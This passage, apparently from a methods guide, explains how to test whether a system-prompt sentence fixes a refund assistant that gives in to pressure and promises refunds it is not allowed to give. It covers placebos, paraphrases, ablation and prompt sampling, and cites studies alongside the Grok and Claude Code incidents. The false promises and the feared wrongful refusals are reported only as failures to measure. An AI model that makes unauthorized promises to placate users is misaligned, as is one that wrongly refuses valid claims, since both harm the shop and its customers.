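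Chen and colleagues found less benefit from summaries. On 200 of their scenarios, visible summaries of the conversation so far raised one model's pass rate by 7.3%, but neither these summaries nor two other aids raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%. The tasks may explain the difference. Laban and colleagues' models had to assemble scattered information, while in some of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, a user keeps expanding a request beyond what is feasible. Models there may recognize the limits at first and still end up writing the plan. The refund assistant had also stated the limit correctly before giving in, so reminding it might not be enough.

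### The smallest set of extra arms

The shop's tester put the sentence in the system prompt and started a new chat. The tester needs to run only two more arms to separate the sentence's effect at the fourth turn from its effect through earlier replies. The failure rates are the invented ones from above.

| Arm | First three replies | Sentence in the system prompt for the fourth reply | Failure rate |
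|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh baseline | New | No | 40% |
| Fix at the fourth turn only | Copied from the fresh baseline | Yes | 25% |
| Fix from the start | New | Yes | 10% |

The fresh baseline shows how often the conversation fails after a restart with no fix. The drop from 40% to 25% is the effect at the fourth turn, and the drop from 25% to 10% is the effect through the earlier replies. The middle arm requires only one new reply for each baseline run. The tester should copy the first three replies from every baseline run, including those that passed, because using only the customer's failed conversation would bring back the bias from choosing replies that led to a failure.

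A tester who typed a recap and the new rule into the failed chat has more possible explanations for the result to separate. The four arms below all start from the same saved conversation, and the tester has already run the third.

| Arm | False promise still visible | Text in the added message |
|---|---|---|
| Second attempt | Yes | "Please answer the refund question." |
| Second attempt with facts | Yes | The same request, plus the delivery date and the 30-day limit |
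| Second attempt with facts and fix | Yes | The same request and facts, plus the new sentence |
| Facts and fix without the mistake | No | The same request, facts and new sentence |

The second attempt alone shows the effect of the extra turn. Adding the facts then shows the effect of repeating them, and adding the new sentence shows the effect of the instruction. Deleting the false promise shows whether it matters. To test position as well, the tester can move the facts and the new sentence from the last arm into the system prompt and leave the rest unchanged. If the original message also called the previous answer wrong, the tester needs one more arm with that remark added.

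The shop can avoid most of this work. It can't follow every false promise with a correction, so a correction is useful only for finding a good sentence to put in the system prompt. Once the sentence is there, the three arms in the first table are enough to separate the effects of a restart, the fourth turn and the earlier replies. They don't show whether different wording would have worked as well.

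All of these arms replay the customer's original messages, so they can't show how customers would react to the fix. If the new sentence makes the assistant blunter, real customers may argue harder or leave earlier. To measure this, the tester would have to rerun both the fresh baseline and the fix from the start with a live or simulated customer, who gets the same facts and the same instructions about when to give up in both arms.

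## Whether the wording of the fix caused the change

Suppose the tester has run the system prompt many times with and without the new sentence, using the same customer messages and a fresh start each time, and the sentence does cut the failure rate from 40% to 10%. The sentence states a rule about refunds, but it also makes the prompt longer, changes its last line and adds the word "Never". Any of these could have helped, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

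The cause matters when someone next edits the prompt. If the rule itself prevents the false promise, a colleague can probably reword or translate it safely. But if adding any line would have had the same effect, adding another unrelated line might undo the fix.

### A placebo, a paraphrase and an ablation

A placebo instruction is added text of similar length, form and position to the fix that says nothing about the failure. The tester could replace the refund sentence with this one:

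> Never put an emoji in a reply, even if the customer keeps using them.

It has as many words as the fix and the same structure, but it doesn't mention refunds, time limits or insistent customers.

A paraphrase of the fix does the opposite, keeping the meaning and changing the words:

> Refuse every refund request made more than 30 days after delivery, however often the customer repeats it.

An ablation removes one part of the prompt at a time and reruns the conversation after each removal. Suppose the shop's system prompt had four lines before the tester added the fix:

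> 1. You are the customer assistant of an online shop.
> 2. Customers can return an item for a refund within 30 days of delivery.
> 3. Apologize when a customer is unhappy.
> 4. Do everything you can to leave the customer satisfied.

In an ablation, the tester removes one line of the prompt, reruns the conversation, and restores that line before removing the next. Removing the new sentence only recreates the baseline arm, so for a one-line fix, ablation is mainly useful for finding which old lines contribute to the failure. If the fix were a whole paragraph, ablation could also show which of its sentences the shop needs.

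The placebo splits the effect of the fix into two parts:

effect of the fix = (baseline rate − placebo rate) + (placebo rate − fixed rate)

The first bracket is the effect of adding this neutral line, and the second is the fix's additional effect. If the assistant fails 30% of the time with the emoji sentence, the neutral line accounts for 10 points of the 30-point drop in the failure rate, and the refund sentence accounts for the other 20.

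### What the results would imply

In each row of this table, the failure rate is 40% at baseline and 10% with the original fix.

| Rate with the placebo | Rate with the paraphrase | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | The refund rule prevents the failure in either wording |
| 10% | 10% | An extra line prevents the failure, whatever its subject |
| 25% | 10% | The extra line and the refund rule each account for half of the effect |
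| 40% | 40% | The fix works only in its original wording |

If the fix works in one wording only, the tester should first check that the paraphrase has the same meaning. "Refunds are available for 30 days" would leave out the part about insistence, which may be what matters. If several faithful paraphrases also fail, something about the original wording must be responsible, perhaps the opening "Never". The shop can still use that sentence, but only word for word, and it should test again after any edit to the prompt or update to the model.

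If the placebo works as well as the fix, the placebo may not be neutral. A ban on emoji, for example, could make the assistant more formal, which might make it refuse more firmly. The tester can check by trying neutral lines on other subjects, such as date formats.

Another useful control is the instruction "Never agree to change a delivery address, even if the customer keeps insisting." This is not a placebo, because it tells the model to resist pressure. But if it also cuts the failure rate to 10%, telling the model to be firm is enough, and the prompt doesn't need a rule about refunds.

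Running each control once provides very little evidence. One pass with the emoji sentence would favor the view that this sentence works as well as the fix by a ratio of only 1.5 to 1, the same as the ratio in favor of the fix after its one pass.

### Experiments with placebo text

Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, found a case where irrelevant text helped as much as relevant text. They trained a small model on 92 million words of French and tested it on English questions. Adding a list of French–English word pairs before each question seemed to raise scores by 5 to 9 percentage points on three tasks, as if the model were using the list as a dictionary. They then tried unrelated word pairs, and pairs that repeated the same English word and so had no translation.

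| Text before the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| Relevant word pairs | 46.1% |
| Unrelated word pairs | 46.4% |
| English words paired with themselves | 45.4% |

The unrelated pairs did slightly better than the relevant ones. Much of the original gain had come from the answer format, which was English in the prompts without a list and French in the prompts with one. Once every arm used the French format, the gain shrank to about two points.

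This is weak evidence about the shop's assistant. The model has only 125 million parameters, scored close to chance, and on one of the three tasks scored 54% in all four conditions. Wasserman and Beauchemin also describe the test as a diagnostic they devised along the way and did not preregister. A larger model might actually use a relevant list. But without the placebo, they could have reported that a dictionary helped their model translate words.

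İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, set the rules of a placebo test before running it. In each arm, a small code-writing model had four tries at each of 40 programming tasks that it had found hard. A task counted as solved if any try passed a set of tests. In one arm, a controller (a program that writes the prompts) chose what information to include about the errors in failed programs, and it learned from the results as it went. A placebo arm kept the task and the layout but replaced the facts about the error with filler.

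The model solved 12 tasks with the filler and 10 with the real error information. It solved 8 when the prompt described errors from a different task, and 7 when the controller did not learn during the test. İşcan had required the real information to beat each placebo by at least five tasks and the non-learning controller by at least three. The real information met only the three-task requirement, so a researcher who had not used placebos might have credited it with an improvement.

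A difference of two tasks in 40 does not show that filler is better, and İşcan stresses that the study did not test whether the two prompts were equally good. The model was also small, with 1.5 billion parameters. The result does not show that the error information helps.

An early version of İşcan's placebo left out the programming task as well as the error information, so almost any prompt that stated the task would have done better than it. İşcan noticed this in a pilot and put the task back. The shop's tester would make the same mistake by replacing the whole system prompt with neutral text, because that would remove the 30-day policy too.

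Placebo text does not always reproduce the effect. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely two events were to be connected when the evidence was ambiguous. In one scenario, a boss and a coworker exchange many emails the day before someone else misses a promotion. A reminder to consider other explanations and acknowledge uncertainty lowered the ratings given by three open models by 17% to 26%.

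To find out what the reminder changed inside the models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. They compared the reminder with a placeholder of about the same length, which contained only instructions to read carefully, follow the rating scale and justify the answer. Both texts affected features related to instructions and sentence structure, but only the reminder strongly increased features related to analysis and causal reasoning.

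In this case, the content of the reminder had an effect that extra length and a generic instruction did not. But the comparison measured internal activity, so it does not show whether the placeholder would have lowered the ratings. The placeholder, a request to read carefully, could also influence an answer, so it is less neutral than a sentence about emoji.

### A gender edit and a plain paraphrase

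Researchers who study bias often change one detail in a prompt and count how many answers change. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that such counts mean little unless they are compared with the effect of an edit that preserves the prompt's meaning. The researchers swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, after removing those where gender mattered to the answer. An 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer to 14.9% of them.

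The model also changed its answer to 14.1% of the questions when the researchers instead reworded one randomly chosen sentence, changing about as many tokens as the gender swap had. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two rates (p = 0.27), so the changes after the gender swap may not reflect gender bias. A model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.038).

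The paraphrase here acts as a placebo because, unlike a paraphrase of the shop's fix, it rewords text unrelated to the researchers' question. The shop's tester could run a similar control by leaving the fix out and changing the second line of the prompt to "The shop refunds items that customers return within 30 days of delivery." If that alone lowered the failure rate, the assistant would be sensitive to small changes in its prompt, and the tester should be more cautious about crediting the new rule.

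The comparison edit also has to be about the same size as the edit under test. In a separate experiment on medical advice, Yang and colleagues found that a small model changed more answers as they reworded more of the prompt. On whether patients could manage at home, 6% of answers changed when they replaced 5% of the tokens, and 14% changed when they replaced 60%.

A control that changes too few tokens can make an edit look more important than it is. Adding expressive language, such as exclamations and the word "really", made the 70-billion-parameter model change its answer to the same question 10 percentage points more often than adding one irrelevant sentence did. The difference was only 2 points when the control was a paraphrase that changed as many tokens as the expressive language did.

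Rerunning an unchanged prompt does not replace this control. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the output more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change the output significantly more than a paraphrase of similar size did. The shop can use an A/A comparison to measure how much replies vary with the same prompt, but not how much they would vary if the prompt contained a different, equally irrelevant sentence.

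A strict control could also hide a real effect. To check for this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, so the method detected an obvious effect. They caution that a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which makes real effects harder to detect. An edit that changes answers no more often than a paraphrase does may therefore still have an effect.

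### Why one placebo may not be enough

Yang and colleagues counted answers that changed in any direction, while the shop wants its failure rate to go down. Suppose half of all neutral sentences would raise the refund conversation's failure rate from 40% to 60%, and the other half would lower it to 20%. Neutral sentences would then have no effect on average, but a tester who tried only one would see it either hurt or help, and might draw the wrong conclusion in either case.

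The solution is to compare the fix with several placebos. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar idea for future work, in which researchers would test an edit against a whole distribution of acceptable edits. If the fix is no better than a random neutral sentence, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking by failure rate. Among *k* placebos, ignoring ties, the chance that it comes first is

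1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

With one placebo, the chance is 50%, and with four it is 20%. Getting it down to 5% takes 19 placebos, each run as many times as the fix. That is a lot of work to test one sentence, but three or four placebos would at least show whether neutral text often moves the failure rate by 20 or 30 points.

The ranking is fair only if the tester chose the fix before making these runs. If the tester chose it because it did best in an earlier search, the ranking needs new runs and can't reuse the ones from that search.

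### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Researchers disagree about how sensitive language models are to changes that don't affect a prompt's meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model released in 2023. İşcan also cites research in which the choice of template alone reduced performance to the level of guessing, and the effects were largest in smaller models.

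In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and argued that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring. Some benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers without letting it write a full reply. Others search the reply for an exact form of words. A new template can lead a model to phrase the same correct answer differently, and a rigid scoring program then marks it wrong. When the researchers had a language model judge the meaning of the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates.

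The French experiment partly supports their argument, because much of the supposed benefit of the word lists disappeared once all the prompts used the same answer format. The shop would avoid this problem by having a tester read the replies, but could run into it with an automatic check that counts every reply containing "60 days" as a failure. "I can't confirm a limit of 60 days" would fail, while "The limit is 30 days" would pass. If the new sentence only made the assistant mention 60 days less often in its refusals, the measured failure rate would fall even though the sentence prevented no false promises.

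Even with better scoring, the wording of a prompt may still affect a single conversation. Hua and colleagues looked at scores over whole benchmarks, and an average can stay steady while individual answers change like those Yang and colleagues counted, so both findings can be true of the same model. The shop shouldn't assume that every small edit will transform its assistant, or that this particular refund conversation is insensitive to wording.

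### Removing one line at a time

Ablation can help the tester find what in the old prompt caused the false promise. The tester leaves out the new sentence and removes each of the four original lines in turn. The failure rates below are invented.

| Line removed from the old prompt | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 1. The assistant's role | 40% |
| 2. The 30-day refund policy | 85% |
| 3. The instruction to apologize | 35% |
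| 4. The instruction to satisfy the customer | 12% |

Removing the refund policy makes things much worse because the assistant then has no basis for refusing. Removing the instruction to satisfy the customer helps almost as much as adding the new sentence did. The shop could therefore reword line 4, perhaps to "Help the customer as far as the shop's policies allow", and might not need the extra prohibition.

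xAI, the company that develops the chatbot Grok, used ablation after a public failure in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. In its account of the incident, xAI attributed the problem to an update to the software around the model, rather than to the model itself. The company said it had run multiple ablations and experiments on Grok's instructions and identified three lines as responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

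The explanation is plausible, since a chatbot that matches the tone of an extremist post may well write something extreme. But xAI did not publish failure rates with and without each line, the number of runs, or the test posts. It also did not report whether each line caused the failure alone or only in combination with the others, or whether removing an unrelated line would have helped too, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence was. Anthropic has also used ablation to examine an instruction about verbosity.

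Removing lines one at a time can miss causes that overlap. Suppose the instruction to apologize and the instruction to satisfy the customer are each enough to keep the failure rate at 40%. Removing either one leaves the rate unchanged, so a tester might conclude that neither matters, although removing both would cut the rate to 10%. Testing every combination of four lines takes 2⁴ = 16 versions of the prompt, which is feasible, but 20 lines would take more than a million. A tester with a long prompt can instead remove half of the lines, keep the half that still produces the failure, and divide it again. This can also miss a failure that needs one line from each half.

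Removing a line also shortens the prompt and moves the lines after it, so an ablation needs its own placebo. The tester can replace the line with a neutral sentence of similar length, much as Li and colleagues padded their one-word replies to the length of the originals. If the failure rate stays at about 12% when a sentence about date formats replaces line 4, the shorter prompt did not cause the improvement. If the rate returns to 40%, the tester has no good grounds for blaming the instruction to satisfy the customer.

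## Whether the fix works on other prompts and does harm elsewhere

Suppose the placebos and paraphrases all suggest that the refund rule itself prevents the false promise. To measure the effect precisely, the tester runs the customer's four messages 1,000 times in each arm, and the failure rate falls from 40% to 10%. The margin of error on that 30-point drop is about 4 points. The shop now has a precise estimate of how the rule affects replies to these four messages. But none of the 2,000 runs included a customer who claims that a manager has approved the refund, or one who is owed a refund, so the shop still doesn't know how the rule affects the replies those customers would get.

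### Large effects that cancel out

An effect can be large and repeatable on one prompt but disappear when averaged over many. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions and ran each question 100 times with each of several prompts. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

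GPT-4o's share of correct answers differed between these two openings by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. In each direction, at least ten questions showed a gap of 22 points or more.

Over the whole set of questions, the gaps largely cancelled out. The researchers counted how many questions each model answered correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90 and in at least 51. For GPT-4o, the two openings differed by 0, 3.5 and 4 points on these counts, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For GPT-4o mini, the only significant difference was on the count of at least 51 runs, where "Please" led by 6.6 points.

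A tester who had studied politeness on only the first of those questions would have found an apparent gain of 61 points, with 100 runs per arm and a p-value below 0.001. The conclusion would have been sound for that question, but applying it to questions in general would have been a bad mistake. Some of the smaller gaps are probably due to luck, since the researchers picked out the largest of 198 without correcting for that selection, but a 61-point gap with 100 runs per arm is too large to explain that way.

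The refund sentence is more likely to work on other prompts than the word "please". It states a rule about the failure, so it should change the responses to most refund disputes in the same direction. But the change may be much larger for some disputes than for others, and the tester wrote the sentence while looking at only one.

### Test items as a sample

Psychologists faced this problem earlier with words and pictures. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate it with two titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. One title says that a brain region reacts more to three particular nouns, including "chair", than to three particular verbs, including "run". The other makes the same claim about nouns and verbs in general. Both titles could describe the same data, but the general one covers thousands of words that nobody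 tested.

Herbert H. Clark named the mistake in a 1973 article, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers treat test items as fixed if they draw conclusions only about those items, and as random if they regard them as a sample from a larger set. The fallacy is to analyse the items as fixed and then draw conclusions about the larger set. Westfall and colleagues trace the complaint back further, to the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, who thought many language studies had little point if their conclusions held only for the words used.

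Almost forty years after Clark's article, Judd, Westfall and Kenny wrote in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that psychologists still seldom accounted for the sampling of items, despite these warnings. They showed that ignoring it could seriously bias the results. Their remedy was the mixed model, a statistical analysis that simultaneously estimates how much results vary between participants and between items.

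Testing more people does not solve the problem, and it can make the overconfidence worse. Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments with moderate variation between items, which the usual analysis ignores. Accounting for that variation shrank the effect, measured relative to its uncertainty, by 17% when 16 participants saw 64 items, the smallest reduction, and by 67% when 64 participants saw 16 items. The additional participants made the average response to those 16 items very precise, but they did not make the items more representative. Rerunning a single prompt has the same drawback. In simulations for *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that ignoring one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

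Wells and Windschitl argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) that a study with only one item per category has an effective sample size of one, however many people take part. In their invented example, a man and a woman ask 1,020 strangers for directions, and the man gets more help. The result might be about men and women, or only about those two people. Wells and Windschitl exclude from this criticism experiments that use the same item in both conditions, because the item then can't explain the difference between them. The shop's test is like that, since both arms use the same four messages. The size of the difference may still depend on the messages, and Wells and Windschitl acknowledge that this question of generality remains.

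Schuurman (2011) summarizes an objection to Clark's argument by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who pointed out that experimenters often don't choose their items at random, and that carefully matching items between conditions removes much of the bias. Two runs on the same prompt are matched as closely as possible. This keeps a tester from comparing an easy customer in one arm with a difficult one in the other, but it can't show whether the fix helps both customers equally. The lack of random choice weakens the shop's position. The fix mentions a customer who "keeps insisting" because this customer did, so it probably works better here than in the average refund dispute.

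Sometimes only one prompt matters. If the shop's website had a button that sent the same complaint every time, reruns of that complaint would cover every customer who pressed it. Otherwise, the tester can follow the example of the two titles and state the result as narrowly as possible: "The sentence reduces false promises to a customer who sends these four messages." Extending that claim to "insistent customers" requires evidence from other insistent customers.

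Yarkoni later proposed assuming, as a cautious default, that a result holds only in situations very similar to the original. *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, a commentary on that proposal, argues that even this can be too generous because the result may not hold in the original situation either. One pair of runs can't rule out that possibility for the refund conversation, though a thousand reruns can.

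### The variance of the average effect

The tester can calculate how much precision comes from more reruns and how much from more prompts. Suppose the tester draws *m* prompt sequences at random from the shop's refund disputes and runs each *k* times in each arm.

A run scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. The within-prompt variance is the variance of these scores for one prompt. It equals *p*(1 − *p*) for a prompt with failure rate *p*, so it is at most 0.25. Averaging *k* independent runs divides it by *k*. The estimated effect for one prompt is the difference between two such averages, one for each arm, and the variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances. So if both arms have about the same within-prompt variance, chance contributes about 2 × within-prompt variance/*k* to the variance of the estimate.

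The true effect on that prompt also differs from the average effect over all refund disputes. The between-prompt variance measures how widely the true effects are spread, and it adds to the variance from chance. Averaging over *m* prompts divides the total by *m*:

variance of the estimated mean effect = between-prompt variance/*m* + 2 × within-prompt variance/(*mk*)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average effect.

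For example, suppose the between-prompt variance is 0.04 and the within-prompt variance is 0.2. The true effects then have a standard deviation of 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If the average effect is 30 points and the effects are normally distributed, about two thirds of the disputes have an effect between 10 and 50 points, and the sentence makes about one dispute in 15 worse. The tester has 200 runs per arm and must decide how to spread them across prompts.

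| Prompts | Runs of each prompt per arm | Between-prompt part | Within-prompt part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.0400 | 0.002 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.0040 | 0.002 | 0.077 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.053 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.047 |

Every row uses 400 runs. Going from one prompt to ten cuts the standard error by more than half, while going from 50 to 200 makes little difference because random variation between runs of the same prompt already accounts for most of the variance. With a single prompt, increasing to 1,000 runs per arm lowers the standard error only from 0.205 to 0.201, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.2. One run per arm on a single prompt gives a standard error of 0.66.

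The tester with one prompt also can't find out which standard error applies, because estimating the between-prompt variance requires estimated effects from more than one prompt. The 400 results, 200 per arm, fit equally well with a between-prompt variance of 0.0025, which would give a standard error of 0.067, and a variance of 0.09, which would give 0.30.

With several prompts, the tester can estimate how much the fix's true effect varies between prompts. To do this, the tester calculates the variance of the estimated effects and subtracts the part due to chance, 2 × within-prompt variance/*k*, where *k* is the number of runs per arm of each prompt. This requires at least two runs per arm, because within-prompt variance can't be estimated from one. With only one run per arm, the tester can still get a valid standard error for the average effect from how much the difference between arms varies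 across prompts, but can't tell how much of that variation is due to chance and how much to real differences in the effect.

### How large the two kinds of variance are in practice

The variances in the example are invented, but their proportions are realistic for some tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error in comparisons between models. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, because another equally good set would have given a different result. In the shop's test, prediction noise corresponds to the within-prompt part of the formula and data noise to the between-prompt part.

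Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and expressed each kind of noise as a standard error with one answer per question. Prediction noise was about twice as large as data noise on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. It was about six times as large when two versions of a model during training were compared on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. In the refund example, the ratio is √(0.4 ÷ 0.04), or about 3.2.

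Prediction noise isn't always larger than data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, it was larger at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, and the total noise hardly changed. A shop that lowers the temperature to make its tests more consistent may find that verdicts vary less when the same conversation is rerun but vary more between conversations, so the average over all customers is no easier to estimate.

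Running one prompt 200 times per arm reduces the within-prompt part of the standard error to about 0.045 but leaves the between-prompt part at 0.2. Wang's figures may seem to suggest that reruns matter more than new prompts because they come from tests with hundreds of questions, and averaging over 500 questions already makes data noise small.

Wang adds that the problem is easy to overlook because developers often plot two models' scores over the course of training and trust a difference if the curves stay apart. Every point on those curves comes from the same questions, so their wobble reflects prediction noise but not data noise. Likewise, a thousand reruns of the refund conversation can give very steady results and still poorly predict how the fix will work for the next customer.

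Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, appear to have found the opposite balance. They had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. On average, about 80% of the problems received the same verdict in all five runs. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval around a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the least consistent one.

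Zhou and colleagues measured the score of one model at a time, which depends heavily on how hard the problems are. Wang measured the difference between two models on the same problems, where much of the difficulty cancels out. Suppose the new sentence lowers the failure rate from 90% to 60% in one refund dispute and from 40% to 10% in another. The effect is 30 points in both, so the large difference in difficulty adds nothing to the between-prompt variance in the formula. Zhou and colleagues also used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, which makes runs more alike. Wang's measurements are therefore closer to what the shop needs, although they compare models rather than prompts and cover only tasks with right and wrong answers.

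Zhou and colleagues also found that treating every run as a separate problem made the confidence interval only about half as wide as it should have been for conclusions about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for conclusions about those 99 problems alone. A tester who runs 10 refund disputes 20 times each has 200 runs per arm but only 10 disputes, and the calculation has to account for that.

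By this formula, spending a fixed number of runs on more prompts with fewer repeats gives a smaller standard error. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, derive the same rule for the score of a single AI agent. If the variance between questions is five times the variance within them, 100 questions with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 runs each. They also ran agents up to 64 times per question and found that the share of variance due to differences between questions varied widely. On the GAIA benchmark, it was 30% for GPT-4o on the hardest level but 77% for GPT-5 on an easier one.

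A shop can't just copy such a figure from another study, because it can depend on what is measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle, using 10 prompts and 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas the models gave. Reruns of the same prompt on the same model accounted for 11% and 34%, respectively.

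Haase and colleagues cite the fixed-effect fallacy as a reason not to judge a prompt by one output. Their own design has a similar limit, because all ten prompts asked about the same object, a plastic bottle. The percentages might have been different for a brick or a bedsheet.

The mix of prompts also affects the estimate of how much the effect varies. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, scored the tone of 12,933 answers about brands in eight languages. The language of the question accounted for 26% of the variance, but only 5% after he left out the English questions. Similarly, a few disputes about broken kettles could greatly change the shop's estimate. The tester should therefore draw prompts from the disputes the assistant handles, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

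### Customers who should get a refund

Testing the fix on more disputes with customers who aren't owed a refund would show how widely it works, but not whether it does harm. The tester's rule fails a run only if the assistant grants or promises a refund outside the 30 days, so an assistant that refused every refund would always pass. Refusal is always correct on the failing prompt, so the tester can't tell whether the assistant now applies the limit correctly or has become too strict.

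"Never agree to a refund after 30 days" is also a broader rule than the shop's policy, which gives customers 30 days to return an item. The sentence could cause mistakes in conversations like these:

| Conversation | Correct reply | Possible mistake with the new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The customer sent the kettle back on day 29 and asks on day 36 where the money is | Confirm the refund | Refuse because more than 30 days have passed |
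| The kettle arrived broken, the customer writes on day 31, and the shop accepts faulty items for a year | Accept the claim | Treat it as a late return |
| A manager has approved an exception, and the order notes confirm it | Honor the exception | Treat the customer as one who "keeps insisting" |
| The customer asks for the third time when a parcel will arrive | Give the delivery date | Answer as if the customer were arguing |

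A prompt-based fix can produce too much of the wanted behavior, as it did with the two Claude models that overcorrected in *SWAY*. It can also hurt performance on another task. GPT-4o scored lower on function calls after Laban and colleagues added their sentence about clarification.

Even a fix that works exactly as measured can increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose that in one month, 50 customers insist on a refund they aren't owed, and another 100 have a valid claim after day 30. The sentence cuts the rate of false promises from 40% to 10%, so their number falls from 20 to 5. If it also raises the share of valid claims that the assistant refuses from 5% to 25%, wrongful refusals rise from 5 to 25. The assistant now makes 30 mistakes instead of 25. The shop might still prefer this, because an employee can reverse a refusal more easily than a promise, but it needs to count both kinds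 of mistake to decide.

Trying a valid claim once is not enough either. With the added sentence, the assistant in this example still handles three out of four valid claims correctly, so a single run would probably show no problem. If a run goes wrong, the tester also needs runs without the sentence for comparison, because the old prompt already refused 5% of valid claims.

The tester might respond by narrowing the rule, for instance to "Never agree to a return that the customer starts more than 30 days after delivery, unless the item arrived faulty." This may protect valid claims, but an insistent customer could now claim that the kettle was faulty all along. The narrower rule is a new fix, so the earlier results for the failing prompt don't apply to it.

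### Anthropic's limit on reply length

A prompt change can pass much more testing than the shop's and still do harm. In April 2026, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote more than its predecessor. The extra text made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. Among other remedies, the company added length limits to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding assistant. The instruction capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

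Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that staff tested the change for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations they ran. The company released the change with the model on April 16.

By then, users had been complaining about Claude Code for over a month. Anthropic traced the complaints to the length limit and two earlier changes. On March 4, it had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. On March 26, it had introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. At first, the company had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

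During the investigation, engineers ran more ablations on the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the length limit in its April 20 release, four days after introducing it.

The first round of tests lasted weeks but apparently included too few of the tasks that the limit made worse. Running the same tests for longer probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, just as rerunning the refund conversation more times can't reveal a wrongful refusal.

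The evidence for the harm is incomplete because Anthropic did not name the evaluation or publish the number of runs, the margin of error or the results of the other evaluations. Running many evaluations also makes a false alarm more likely. If a harmless change had a 5% chance of appearing harmful on each of 20 independent evaluations, at least one would show harm 64% of the time. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also attributes the harm to the limit in combination with other prompt changes, so the limit might have done less damage in a different prompt. The limit can't have caused the complaints from March because it wasn't yet in the product.

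Removing the line was still a reasonable decision, since the company gave up little by doing so and had other ways to shorten replies. But a drop of 3 percentage points is hard to detect. With the invented variances from the refund example, even 200 prompts with one run per arm give a standard error of 4.7 points.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It will apply instructions written for one model only to that model. It will also put changes that might make the model less capable through a longer trial period and release them gradually.

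The shop could do something similar on a small scale. It could keep a set of valid claims and ordinary questions, and run them with and without each new sentence before adding it to the prompt. It could then introduce the sentence for a small share of customers and have an employee read the refusals as well as the promises.

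## How to design a test with many prompts and repeated runs

The shop has a precise result for one customer's four messages, but it wants to know what the new sentence does for everyone who asks for a late refund. To find out, the tester needs many conversations, several runs of each in both arms, and rules written down before the first run. The plan uses 40 conversations with 5 runs of each per arm, for 400 runs in total.

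### The failure and the population

The tester's old failure rule covers the first four replies of one conversation. The new conversations will vary in length, so under the new rule a run fails if any reply grants or promises a refund that the shop's policy does not allow. An offer of store credit for the full price now counts as a failure too, because it costs the shop about as much as a refund.

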